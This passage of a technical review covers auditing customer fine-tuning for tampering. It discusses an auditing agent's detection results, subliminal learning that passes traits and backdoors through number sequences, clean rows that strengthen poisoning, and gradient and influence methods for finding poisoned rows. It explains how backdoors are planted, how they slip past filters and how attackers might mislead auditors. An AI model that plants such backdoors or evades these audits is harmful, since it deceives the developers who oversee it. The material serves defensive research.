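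In one audit, the agent worked out a private code from three rows of the training data, then sent a harmful request in that code to both the original and the fine-tuned model. The original model treated the message as gibberish, but the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same code, which the agent decoded. A benchmark in plain English would not have elicited that answer, and a content filter did not flag the encoded rows.

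The experiment compares access levels less completely than the table suggests. Every combination of two or more tools includes the data, so the experiment doesn't test a strong investigator working from the models alone. AuditBench's agent could hold long conversations with its target, whereas this one could only ask single questions. In addition, the risk score mostly measures whether a model helps with harmful requests, so a model that secretly favours one company's researchers might get a low score even if the agent noticed the favouritism.

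### Why more tools did not always help

Letting the agent query the models lowered its detection rate from 23.1% with the data alone to 20.3%. The agent was better at provoking malicious models, but it also gave some harmless ones higher scores.

Some of those higher scores reflected real weaknesses in the models. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and an agent that can tailor its prompts will sometimes find those weaknesses. The model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent or useful. The model trained to write insecure code for teaching could give an attacker working exploits. The agent also rated the protein dataset as risky because it concluded that the rows contained false medical information. Egler and colleagues concede that a strong auditor can break the safeguards of a harmless model. A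 high score is therefore weak evidence that the customer tampered with the model.

The exact detection rates also depend on very few harmless cases. A 1% false positive rate is one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless fine-tunes. With all tools and a threshold of 9, the agent caught the malicious model in 90 of 160 audits (56.2%) and raised one false alarm. Avoiding that false alarm would have cut the detections to 10 of 160.

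The same problem explains why adding Python to the other tools appears to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2% in the table. The combinations with and without Python have the same AUROC, and their detection rates differ by less than a percentage point at a 5% false positive rate. Very high scores on a few audits of harmless fine-tuning runs are enough to produce the larger gap. At 5%, detection is between 57.6% and 60.1% for all four combinations that include the data and a benchmark, so the evidence for preferring the full set of tools is weak.

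Even if the 100 audits were independent, one false alarm would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%. They are not independent, because 20 audits of one model provide little evidence about the false-alarm rate on the next customer's dataset. A sixth harmless dataset could have produced false alarms in most of its audits, which matters a great deal to a company whose customers are mostly honest.

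Repeating the audit looks more promising than adding tools. In another configuration, ten agents each audited the model, and an eleventh read their reports and investigated further. Using only the training data and single questions to the model, this group detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. The group's rate rose only to 55.8% when the researchers allowed 5% false positives, so it depends much less than the single agent's rate on the scores of one or two harmless audits. A single audit with these tools took several minutes and cost about $1, so ten would cost about $10, compared with $120 for the average fine-tuning job.

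With all tools, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. It gave some of its highest average scores to the insecure code with a trigger, perhaps because Sonnet 4's training data included material about sleeper agents. When only 1% of the rows were bad, the agent usually missed them until it had the summary tool, which covers the whole dataset. An attacker who knows about the agent could write rows meant to distract it or persuade it that the data is safe. Egler and colleagues tried and failed to distract the agent, but they expect that a skilled attacker might succeed.

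The agent did worst on the number sequences. When it gave them a high score, it often did so for the wrong reason. It suspected that the repeated instruction to reply with "just the numbers" was a way to get around the safeguards, and used similar wording to get harmful answers.

### Subliminal learning

Reading the number sequences more carefully would probably not have helped. They illustrate subliminal learning, in which a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through data unrelated to the trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to tell a small OpenAI model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded incorrectly formatted replies, kept 10,000 of the rest, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them without the owl prompt. The copy named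 the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt had no comparable effect.

Harmful traits can spread in the same way. In a second experiment, Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They removed every list containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of harmless teachers. In a third experiment, the misaligned teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers discarded wrong answers and anything a language model flagged as suspicious, which removed 56% of the teacher's output. The student trained on the remaining solutions gave misaligned answers about 8% of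 the time.

The researchers looked for the traits in the filtered data in three ways. People inspected the most common outputs, a language model classified the rows, and the researchers put the rows into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the preference. None of these methods reliably detected the traits. The third is the closest to what an auditing agent does. The model develops a preference for owls when it is trained on the numbers, but shows no sign of one when the numbers are only in its prompt.

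The explanation Cloud and colleagues give depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose that a small change Δ to those weights gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the model's outputs on the training prompts change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by approximately JΔ. A student that takes one small step towards those outputs, with squared error as its loss and η as its learning rate, changes its weights by

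student's step = η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction whatever the prompts are about, unless Δ has no effect on the outputs for those prompts. A student that starts from other weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version, but it too covers only a single small step. The result explains why a trait can spread through unrelated data, but not how strongly it will spread over a full run.

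Their experiments fit this account. Traits did not pass reliably between different kinds of model, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their starting weights.

### How far the effect reaches

More recent experiments have extended subliminal learning from simple preferences to backdoors. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, then trained students on about 90,000 number sequences from this teacher. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, and never on prompts with male names or no name. For female names the teacher had not seen in training, the rate was 20.2%. The number sequences contain neither names nor French, so an auditor cannot learn what to test by reading them.

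In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess task that a player can win only by cheating. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

These results depend heavily on how the students were trained. In the main backdoor experiment and the chess experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, which carry more information than the numbers it wrote. When Dubiński and colleagues trained the students on only the written numbers, they needed 4.5 million rows to transfer the backdoor, and the French rate peaked at 17.0%.

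Rewording the data may not remove the signal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that preferences also spread through faithful paraphrases of other text. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it.

It is less clear whether traits can pass between unrelated models. Dubiński and colleagues found that a letter-counting skill did not transfer from a Qwen model to a Nemotron model. However, *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes work on "phantom transfer" in which traits and even backdoors crossed model families and survived filtering and paraphrasing. An auditor therefore can't dismiss the risk just because the data came from a different model family.

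The effect also appears fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that animal preferences spread best at intermediate LoRA ranks, less well at low and high ranks, and not at all with full fine-tuning. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that AI research agents found the same pattern across ranks.

The system prompt used in testing can also affect whether a trait appears. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt from training, but in 12.9% with an empty system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%. The training record can therefore still help with data of this kind, because it contains the system prompt from the run, and an auditor who tests the model without that prompt may miss the trait.

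If another model wrote the data, the auditor can also examine that model directly. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests that examining the model and tracking where data comes from may still work where filtering fails. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) recovered animal preferences without knowing them in advance, but they compared the weight changes from several datasets by the same teacher rather than reading the data.

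### When clean rows complete a backdoor

Filters that judge rows one at a time can also miss harmful data because the effect of a row can depend on the rest of the dataset. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that a Claude model could write training data that passed screening and still made a small research model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that diluting poisoned data with clean data can make the poisoning more effective.

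In the main experiment, a teacher model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 number sequences in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. A student model trained only on these sequences never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 sequences that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction. After training on the combined data, the student answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else or nobody.

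The extra training does not explain the change. A student trained on only the poisoned rows for the same number of steps still never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues used twenty times as many poisoned rows and no clean ones, the rate of German answers was at most 4.0%. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 rows, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the rows were poisoned and fell to zero when all or none were.

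They attribute this to the poisoned rows, which leave the cause of the trait ambiguous. Each row contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the student could link German to either. The task is the larger feature, and linking German to it requires a smaller change to the weights. An ordinary question that mentions Michael does not involve the number task, so the student answers it in English. The clean rows contain the task without the trait, which makes the name the better predictor.

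Clarke and colleagues express this idea in a simple regression model, which predicts the share L of the teacher's trait that appears when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean rows, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned rows alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean rows raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated rows leaves it at 0.03. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness of 0.76 to the observed 72.0% is not evidence for the model. The model does predict the rise and fall as the poisoned share changes.

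The effect is not limited to subliminal learning:

| Experiment | Trait | Poisoned rows without the clean rows | With clean rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old bird names after the name Michael | Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on simple tasks under a special system prompt | Misaligned answers under that prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Images of digits with a white patch and the label 7 | Reading other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

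In the second experiment, the untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the special prompt, so the poisoned rows alone had added little. The model trained on the mixture stayed at 4.5% under an ordinary prompt, so a test without the special prompt would have missed the change.

The clean rows have the most effect when they closely resemble the poisoned ones. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number sequences with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. In the cheating experiment, general instructions still raised the rate of misaligned answers to 9.7%, but mathematics problems did not raise it. Ordinary company data could therefore sometimes complete a backdoor by accident, though how often this would happen is unknown.

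The evidence comes from two small language models and an image classifier, all trained on poisoned data that the researchers built for the purpose. Clean rows are not always necessary, since one of the language models learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned rows alone. The regression model does not explain this result. The same language model also learned the backdoor with full fine-tuning, although the backdoor later disappeared in most of those runs. This qualifies Nief and colleagues' claim that subliminal learning is a product of LoRA.

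The main danger for an auditor is wrongly clearing data that produces a backdoor. The auditor should test the model that trained on the full mixture, because a copy trained only on a suspicious batch of rows can appear normal. In the German experiment, testing such a copy would reveal nothing wrong with the 5,000 rows that later produce the backdoor.

An auditor can still use the dataset to choose which tests to run. In the German experiment, the rows do not reveal the behaviour, but the name Michael appears in all 5,000 poisoned rows and in none of the clean ones. An auditor who compares rows from different sources could notice the name, put it into a few ordinary questions, and see the model answer in German. A real dataset may have many such differences, including templates, system prompts and source tags, and the auditor would have to try each one. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing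 or standardising these features before mixing data from different sources. They have not tested this, but removing the names from every row eliminated the German answers in all nine versions of the experiment they tried.

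## Using per-example gradients to flag poisoned data and estimate influence

Reading a training row shows an auditor its contents but not its effect on the model, as with the number sequences that carried a preference for owls. The row's per-example gradient gives a better indication of that effect, because its negative is the direction in which the row alone would move the weights.

Auditors use per-example gradients for filtering and for attribution. To filter, they flag training rows whose gradients have an unusual shape, which they can do without knowing what the bad behaviour might be. Attribution starts from a bad answer the model has already given. Auditors compute the gradient for that answer and look for training rows that push the weights in a similar direction.

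### Earlier filters for classifiers

The first filters of this kind used activations and worked on classifiers. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) trains a network on the untrusted data, collects the activations of its last hidden layer, and splits them into two clusters. The network classifies a poisoned example by its trigger and an ordinary one by its content, so their activations should differ. However, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that the method forms two clusters even when the data is clean. The survey adds that poisoned and clean examples do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel.

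*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) takes the activations of all examples with the same label, subtracts their average from each, and finds the direction in which they vary most. It flags the examples furthest along that direction as suspects. In its experiments, removing the suspects often removed every poisoned example. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of computer code, where backdoors worked every time even with 1% of the data poisoned.

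Both methods compare examples that share a label. A dataset of conversations has no labels in this sense, because almost every answer is different.

### How GradSentry scores a row

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores each row of a fine-tuning dataset separately, before training begins. It uses the gradient of one weight matrix, the output projection, which turns the residual stream after the last layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For this matrix the gradient has a simple form:

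G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

Here pₜ is the list of probabilities that the model gives to each possible token at position t, eₜ is the correct answer in the same format (1 for the actual token and 0 for the rest), and hₜ is the residual stream at that position. Each token therefore contributes one matrix that acts in a single direction. The filter measures how many directions the total uses:

1. It computes G for the row.
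2. It keeps the first eighth of the matrix's rows and the first eighth of its columns, to save time.
3. It finds the 16 largest singular values. Any matrix is a sum of single-direction matrices at right angles to each other, and the singular values are their sizes.
4. It divides each singular value by the total of the 16, which gives shares p₁ to p₁₆, and computes their entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ.
5. It divides the entropy by log 16. The score is 0 if one direction dominates completely and 1 if all 16 are equally strong.
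6. It draws a smoothed histogram of all the scores and sets the threshold at the lowest point between the peaks nearest to 0 and 1. If there are no two clear peaks, it uses 0.7.

With three singular values instead of 16, shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.095 + 0.150 + 0.150, or about 0.39. Shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have an entropy of 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.361, or about 1.09. Dividing each by the maximum for three shares, which is log 3 or about 1.10, gives scores of 0.36 and 0.99. GradSentry would keep the first row and flag the second.

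Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned rows to score higher because their gradients spread over more directions. A poisoned row trains the model both to preserve the normal task and to link the trigger to the attacker's response, while a clean row mostly reinforces directions the model already uses.

### How well it works

The main tests used Llama-2-7B and four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 rows, with one row in ten poisoned. There were four kinds of trigger: rare tokens such as "cf", a fixed sentence about a 3D film, words scattered over different parts of the prompt, and prompts rewritten in biblical style. In every attack, the poisoned answer ended with an invitation to click a malicious link.

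GradSentry flagged every poisoned row in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and models trained on the remaining rows did not learn the backdoor. The table compares it with two other filters, GraCeFul, which clusters gradients, and CUBE, which clusters activations. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged rows that are poisoned.

| Filter | Poisoned rows caught | F1 on WebQA | F1 on the other datasets | Rows kept when none are poisoned |
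|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSentry | 100% | 70–73% | 97–99.9% | 89–99.9% |
| GraCeFul | 89–100% | 94–95% | 99–100% | 52–96% |
| CUBE | 98–100% | 49–53% | 31–71% | 57–91% |

GradSentry is weakest on WebQA, a set of questions from web searches. It caught every poisoned row, but its F1 was about 71% because only a little over half of the rows it flagged were poisoned. In one test, it flagged about 270 harmless rows along with the 340 poisoned ones. Losing a tenth of the harmless data may be acceptable to someone who only wants a safe training set. An auditor who wants to know whether the dataset is poisoned would still have to read the flagged rows, because GradSentry also flags 10.6% of WebQA when nobody has poisoned it.

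The clustering filters do worse when the share of poisoned rows is extreme. Above 50%, where the poisoned rows form the larger cluster, the F1 of both filters dropped to 50% or below. GradSentry caught every poisoned row at shares from 1% to 90%, although its average F1 fell to 82% at shares of 5% or less.

Detection depends heavily on which weight matrix the gradients come from. On one dataset, the output projection gave an F1 of 99.8%, while the best LoRA adapter gave 25% with the automatic threshold and 67% with the best possible threshold. Gradients saved from a LoRA run cover only the adapters, so an auditor can't simply reuse them and needs the data and the starting model to compute the gradients again. At 20 to 50 milliseconds a row, this takes at most about four minutes for 5,000 rows.

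### Whether the score measures poisoning or length

Answer length may explain much of GradSentry's success. If the loss covers only the answer, as is usual, a three-token answer contributes three single-direction matrices, and G has at most three singular values above zero. The row's score can't exceed log 3 / log 16, or 0.40, whatever the answer contains. A row needs at least seven answer tokens to score above 0.7. Ordinary answers in these datasets are usually a name, a date or a short phrase, and the attack adds a clause with a web address.

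Zhao and colleagues do not report a test in which ordinary answers are long and varied, as they are in most conversation data, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. A useful control would be to append an equally long but harmless clause to clean answers. Without that control, the perfect detection rate is good evidence that the method detects this type of attack, but much weaker evidence that it detects poisoned data in general.

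All the attacks also share one target response. A hidden objective taught through thousands of different answers, or a trait carried by number sequences, might leave no unusual shape in any single gradient. Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how the filter works, and who added ordinary sentences to the prompts and put part of the correct answer before the link. GradSentry still caught every poisoned row. They did not test an attacker who searches directly for poisoned rows with low scores, and they limit their claim of robustness accordingly.

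### Deriving the influence of a training row

For attribution, the auditor needs a query, usually a prompt together with the bad answer that the model gave to it. The aim is to estimate how the probability of that answer would change if a given row had more or less weight in training. Let q be the gradient of the loss on the query, g the gradient of the loss on the training row, and H the curvature of the average training loss, meaning the matrix of its second derivatives. The influence-function estimate then follows in four steps:

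1. Suppose training has reached weights θ that minimise the average loss. The gradient of the average loss is zero there.
2. Give one row a small extra weight ε. The minimum moves to θ + Δ, where the gradient of the average loss plus εg must be zero.
3. Near θ, the gradient of the average loss is approximately HΔ. So HΔ + εg = 0, and Δ = −εH⁻¹g.
4. The loss on the query changes by q · Δ = −ε qᵀH⁻¹g.

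The influence score is the product without the minus sign and the ε:

influence = qᵀ H⁻¹ g

A positive score means that giving the row more weight lowers the loss on the bad answer, which makes that answer more likely. If the dataset has N rows, adding a second copy of the row corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing the row corresponds to ε = −1/N.

*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses this sign convention, but *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the change in loss, which is negative for the rows that support the answer. An auditor who confuses the two conventions will read the ranking in reverse.

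An example with two weights shows the effect of the curvature. Let q = (2, 1), and let H be the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. Row A has gradient (1, 0), and row B has gradient (−1, 1).

| | Plain product q · g | Corrected score qᵀH⁻¹g |
|---|---|---|
| Row A | 2×1 + 1×0 = 2 | (2/4)×1 + (1/1)×0 = 0.5 |
| Row B | 2×(−1) + 1×1 = −1 | (2/4)×(−1) + (1/1)×1 = 0.5 |

By the plain product, row A supports the bad answer and row B opposes it, but after the correction they support it equally. The curvature of 4 means that the loss on the rest of the data rises steeply when the first weight changes, so a push on that weight moves it only a quarter as far. Row B pushes the first weight away from the bad answer, but this matters less than its push toward the bad answer on the second weight, which moves easily.

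### What the estimate leaves out

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training reached it, and that the effect of the extra weight is small enough to treat as linear. The first two assumptions fail for large neural networks, because many different parameter settings fit the data about equally well and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum.

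In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) examined why influence scores often disagree with retraining. They split the gap into five parts and found that three account for most of it. First, retraining starts from fresh weights, while the estimate starts from the trained ones. Second, the calculation includes a term that holds the weights near their current values. Third, if the model hasn't finished training, further training without the removed example also changes it for reasons unrelated to the removal. The other two parts, errors from the linear approximation and from solving the equations, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

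Influence scores closely match the effect of continuing training from the current model with one row's weight changed and a penalty on any movement away from the current weights and outputs. This makes them useful for ranking rows by how strongly they support an answer now. They are weaker evidence of whether the model would have the backdoor if the suspicious rows had never been in the data, which is what an auditor usually wants to know. A backdoor may also depend on hundreds of similar rows, in which case removing any one of them would change almost nothing.

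### EK-FAC

For a model with seven billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so it is too large to store or invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) estimated influence in models of up to 52 billion weights using an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

They first replace H with a related matrix, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature, and add a small damping constant λ to its diagonal so that it always has an inverse. EK-FAC then simplifies this matrix in three stages:

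1. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own, much smaller curvature matrix.
2. Within a layer, one token's gradient is the product of the layer's input activations and the gradient at its output. EK-FAC treats these two as independent. It then needs only a matrix A that describes how the inputs vary together and a matrix S that does the same for the output gradients. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the full curvature matrix has about 280 trillion entries, while A and S together have 34 million.
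3. The eigenvectors of A and S define a set of directions for the layer's weights. EK-FAC measures the curvature along each direction from sampled gradients, which is more accurate than multiplying the eigenvalues of A and S.

To apply the inverse, the program expresses the query gradient in these directions, divides each component by its curvature plus λ, and converts the result back. The example with rows A and B used λ = 0. With λ = 1, the scores become 0.4 and 0.1, and as λ grows, the ranking approaches that of the plain products. The choice of λ can change which rows an auditor reads first.

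The program does this once for each query, and then needs one product per training row. Computing the training gradients now takes the most compute. Doing so for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining did, so Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of theirs. A fine-tuning dataset of a few thousand rows is small enough to search completely.

The correction improves the estimates, at least when judged against Bae and colleagues' alternative experiment. EK-FAC matched that experiment more closely than plain gradient products did, both in small networks and in a language model with 810 million weights. In the language model, the passages EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with the query, while those ranked highest by plain products had no noticeable connection to it. But Grosse and colleagues studied only pretraining data and left fine-tuning to future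 work.

### TracIn

Another approach uses the training run itself rather than a minimum of the loss. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from a single update. Training on one row with learning rate η moves the weights by −ηg and lowers the loss on the query by approximately η q · g. The row's influence on the query is the sum of these amounts over every update that used the row. The exact reductions, summed over all rows, equal the total fall in the query's loss during the run, so the method divides that fall among the rows. With batches of b rows, each row's product is divided by b.

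Doing this exactly means replaying the run. The practical version uses the saved checkpoints:

TracIn = Σᵢ ηᵢ (qᵢ · gᵢ)

qᵢ and gᵢ are the query and training gradients at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ is the learning rate used before that checkpoint. The formula assumes training uses each row once between checkpoints. It also gives identical rows identical scores, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes. An exact replay would score them differently depending on when each was used in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

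*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that many users save effort by using only the last checkpoint. This is probably a poor choice, because late in a run the loss has flattened and the gradients are small. In Pruthi and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, one checkpoint from the middle of the run matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did, and several checkpoints from periods when the loss fell quickly did better still. An auditor who receives only the final weights therefore loses some of the method's accuracy.

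TracIn has no curvature correction, so on rows A and B it would give 2η and −η at a single checkpoint. It also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, but language models usually train with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, so the formula needs adjusting. Rows with very large gradients also score highly on many queries. Dividing the product by the lengths of both gradients, which turns it into a cosine, reduces this effect.

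TracIn can also score a row by using the row itself as the query. This score, called self-influence, tends to be high for rows that contradict the rest of the data. Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of a set of small photographs wrong labels and ranked all the images by self-influence. The top fifth of the ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions, although both methods used only the last layer. Unlike isolated labelling errors, however, poisoned rows that share a trigger reinforce the same pattern. The model may soon fit them easily, which would lower their self-influence.

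### Replacing the test answer with a concept

An influence query built from a single answer can mislead the auditor because the answer contains more than the bad behaviour. Kowal and colleagues asked a misaligned model how to get revenge. Its reply recommended a weapon, but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced the reply to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants.

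Their method, Concept Influence, replaces the answer with a direction v in the model's activations that stands for a trait, such as "evil". The quantity of interest is now the concept's activation on a test prompt, v · a, where a is the list of activations at a chosen layer. The rest of the derivation is unchanged. A row's influence is

−∇(v · a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g

and a positive value means that extra weight on the row strengthens the concept. The minus sign appears because the aim is to raise an activation instead of lowering a loss. Kowal and colleagues leave it out of their formula for Concept Influence, so anyone who implements it should check the direction of the ranking on a few rows whose effect is obvious. For the revenge prompt, the method brought up rows about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression, almost all of them from the misaligned half of the data.

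Two much cheaper scores follow from this formula by successive simplification:

1. Ignore the curvature, by setting H to the identity matrix. The score becomes −∇(v · a) · g.
2. Use the chain rule to write both gradients in terms of activations. This gives −vᵀ M ∇ₐL, where ∇ₐL is the gradient of the row's loss with respect to its activations and M describes how weight changes on the training row carry over to the test prompt.
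3. Set M to the identity matrix as well, leaving −v · ∇ₐL. This is positive if training on the row would push its activations along v.
4. Replace −∇ₐL with the difference between the activations for the training answer and those for the answer the model would have written itself. The result, v · [a(training answer) − a(own answer)], is called the projection difference.
5. Drop the model's own answer. The remaining probe score, v · a(training answer), measures only how strongly the row expresses the concept.

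Kowal and colleagues call the scores that take less compute first-order approximations, because they discard the curvature. The third and fourth steps are rougher than that term implies, because M is not close to the identity in general, and the fourth step relies on an intuitive argument that the two quantities point in similar directions.

The probe score and the projection difference can rank rows differently when the model already has some of the trait. Suppose one row's answer scores 5 on a flattery direction, and the model's own answer to the same prompt scores 4.8. Another row's answer scores 3, and the model's own answer scores 0. The probe score ranks the first row higher, but training on it would change the model little. The projection differences are 0.2 and 3, so ranking by projection difference puts the second row higher.

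On 1,000 rows, the probe score took 57 seconds, the projection difference took 142, and Concept Influence took 1,170, not counting the curvature estimate. The projection difference takes longer than the probe score because the model must generate its own answer to every prompt. Both of these faster scores need only the model from before fine-tuning, so a company could apply them before training. They are less reliable when the subject of the training data is far from the trait, as when training on flawed school mathematics makes a model "evil".

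Auditors can sometimes find a concept direction without first suspecting a particular behaviour. In a small experiment, Kowal and colleagues rebuilt the sleeper agent with a story-writing model of 33 million weights. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning using crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, and used the features that appeared only after the sleeper training as concepts. Without information about the trigger or the hateful reply, Concept Influence ranked the poisoned rows near the top, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. This is promising, but the model is tiny and the backdoor is crude.

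### Representation gradient tracing

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces representation gradient tracing (RepT), which estimates influence without weight gradients. RepT gives each row a short signature made of two vectors from one layer. The first is the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the input. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream at the first token of the answer, which shows how the model's state would have to change to produce that answer. RepT measures a row's influence on a query as the cosine between their signatures.

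To test it, Li and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on 5,000 rows, 250 of which were bad. In one dataset, the bad rows were harmful requests with compliant answers. In the other, the bad rows had the trigger "TY" at the start of the prompt and an insult somewhere in the answer. The table shows the percentage of bad rows among the 100 ranked highest. A random ranking would average 5%.

| Method | Harmful answers | Backdoor |
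|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 6–23% | 3–5% |
| TracIn | 11–27% | 5–7% |
| LESS, which uses cosines and allows for Adam | 43–56% | 5–10% |
| RepT | 98–100% | 99.9–100% |

Li and colleagues attribute part of the older methods' failure to the length of the answers. A row's gradient is an average over its tokens, so rows with short answers have larger gradients and score highly just because they are short. Answer length does not explain why LESS, which removes the effect of gradient size, did little better than chance on the backdoor. An insult of a few words in an otherwise normal answer probably contributes little to the average gradient.

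RepT may get its near-perfect scores by finding prompts that the model represents similarly, whether or not they caused the insult. Half of the signature describes the prompt, and every poisoned prompt begins with the same trigger as the query. Li and colleagues found that the two halves of the signature work better together than either does alone, which is evidence against prompt similarity being the full explanation. But they did not include rows that pair the trigger with a normal answer, which would show whether RepT can distinguish examples that caused the insult from those that only resemble the query. They also did not compare RepT with EK-FAC.

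RepT can also score individual tokens. After a model had learned to call silver "Na", the symbol for sodium, RepT identified "Na" in the training answers. It scores only answer tokens, so an auditor can't use these scores to locate a trigger in the prompt.

### What each method needs before it starts

| Method | Evidence from the run | What the auditor must supply | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
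| GradSentry | Data, starting model | Nothing about the behaviour | 20–50 ms per row |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | Data, final model | A bad answer | 19 minutes per 1,000 rows, plus the curvature estimate |
| TracIn | Data, checkpoints, learning rates | A bad answer | 31 minutes for 5,000 rows |
| Concept Influence | Data, final model | A concept direction and test prompts | 20 minutes per 1,000 rows, plus the curvature estimate |
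| Projection difference | Data, starting model | A concept direction | 2.4 minutes per 1,000 rows |
| Probe score | Data, starting model | A concept direction | 1 minute per 1,000 rows |
| RepT | Data, final model | A bad answer | 22 minutes for 5,000 rows |

The times come from different experiments and computers, so only large differences between them are meaningful. They also depend on whether the run used LoRA or full fine-tuning. With LoRA on a model of seven billion weights, TracIn stores about 8 megabytes of gradients per row. With full fine-tuning, it would need 25 gigabytes per row, or about 125 terabytes for 5,000 rows, and Li and colleagues ran out of memory. LESS finished because it compresses its gradients, but it took 140 hours, up from about half an hour with LoRA. RepT took 26 minutes because the size of its signature does not depend on how many weights the run trained.

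To estimate influence, the auditor needs a bad answer to use as the query, and finding one is a bigger obstacle than the computing time. A filter such as GradSentry might help. If it flags rows that share an odd string, the auditor can put that string into a new prompt, record the model's reply, and use the reply as the query.

Attribution methods also rank the rows of any dataset, so some row comes first even when all of them are harmless. Li and colleagues tested only datasets that contained bad rows, so their precision figures don't give a false positive rate for a clean run. An auditor could get a rough idea of that rate by tracing a few ordinary answers from the same model and checking whether their top scores are just as high.

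## Checking attribution by removing data and retraining

An influence score estimates how a model would change if one row had more or less weight in training. Researchers can check such estimates by removing a group of high-scoring rows and training the model again:

1. They rank the training rows by their score for a behaviour.
2. They remove the top share, perhaps 10%, or keep those rows and change their labels.
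3. They retrain from the same starting weights with the same settings.
4. They train another model after removing the same number of rows at random.
5. They measure how often each model shows the behaviour.

Removing random rows serves as a control, because a smaller dataset usually means less training, which can weaken a behaviour whichever rows are missing. An attribution method has found rows that matter only if removing them reduces the behaviour more than removing random rows does. Some researchers also remove the lowest-scoring rows, which should make the behaviour more common.

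The test is expensive because every filter needs at least one new training run, and results vary from run to run.

### Finding bad rows among good ones

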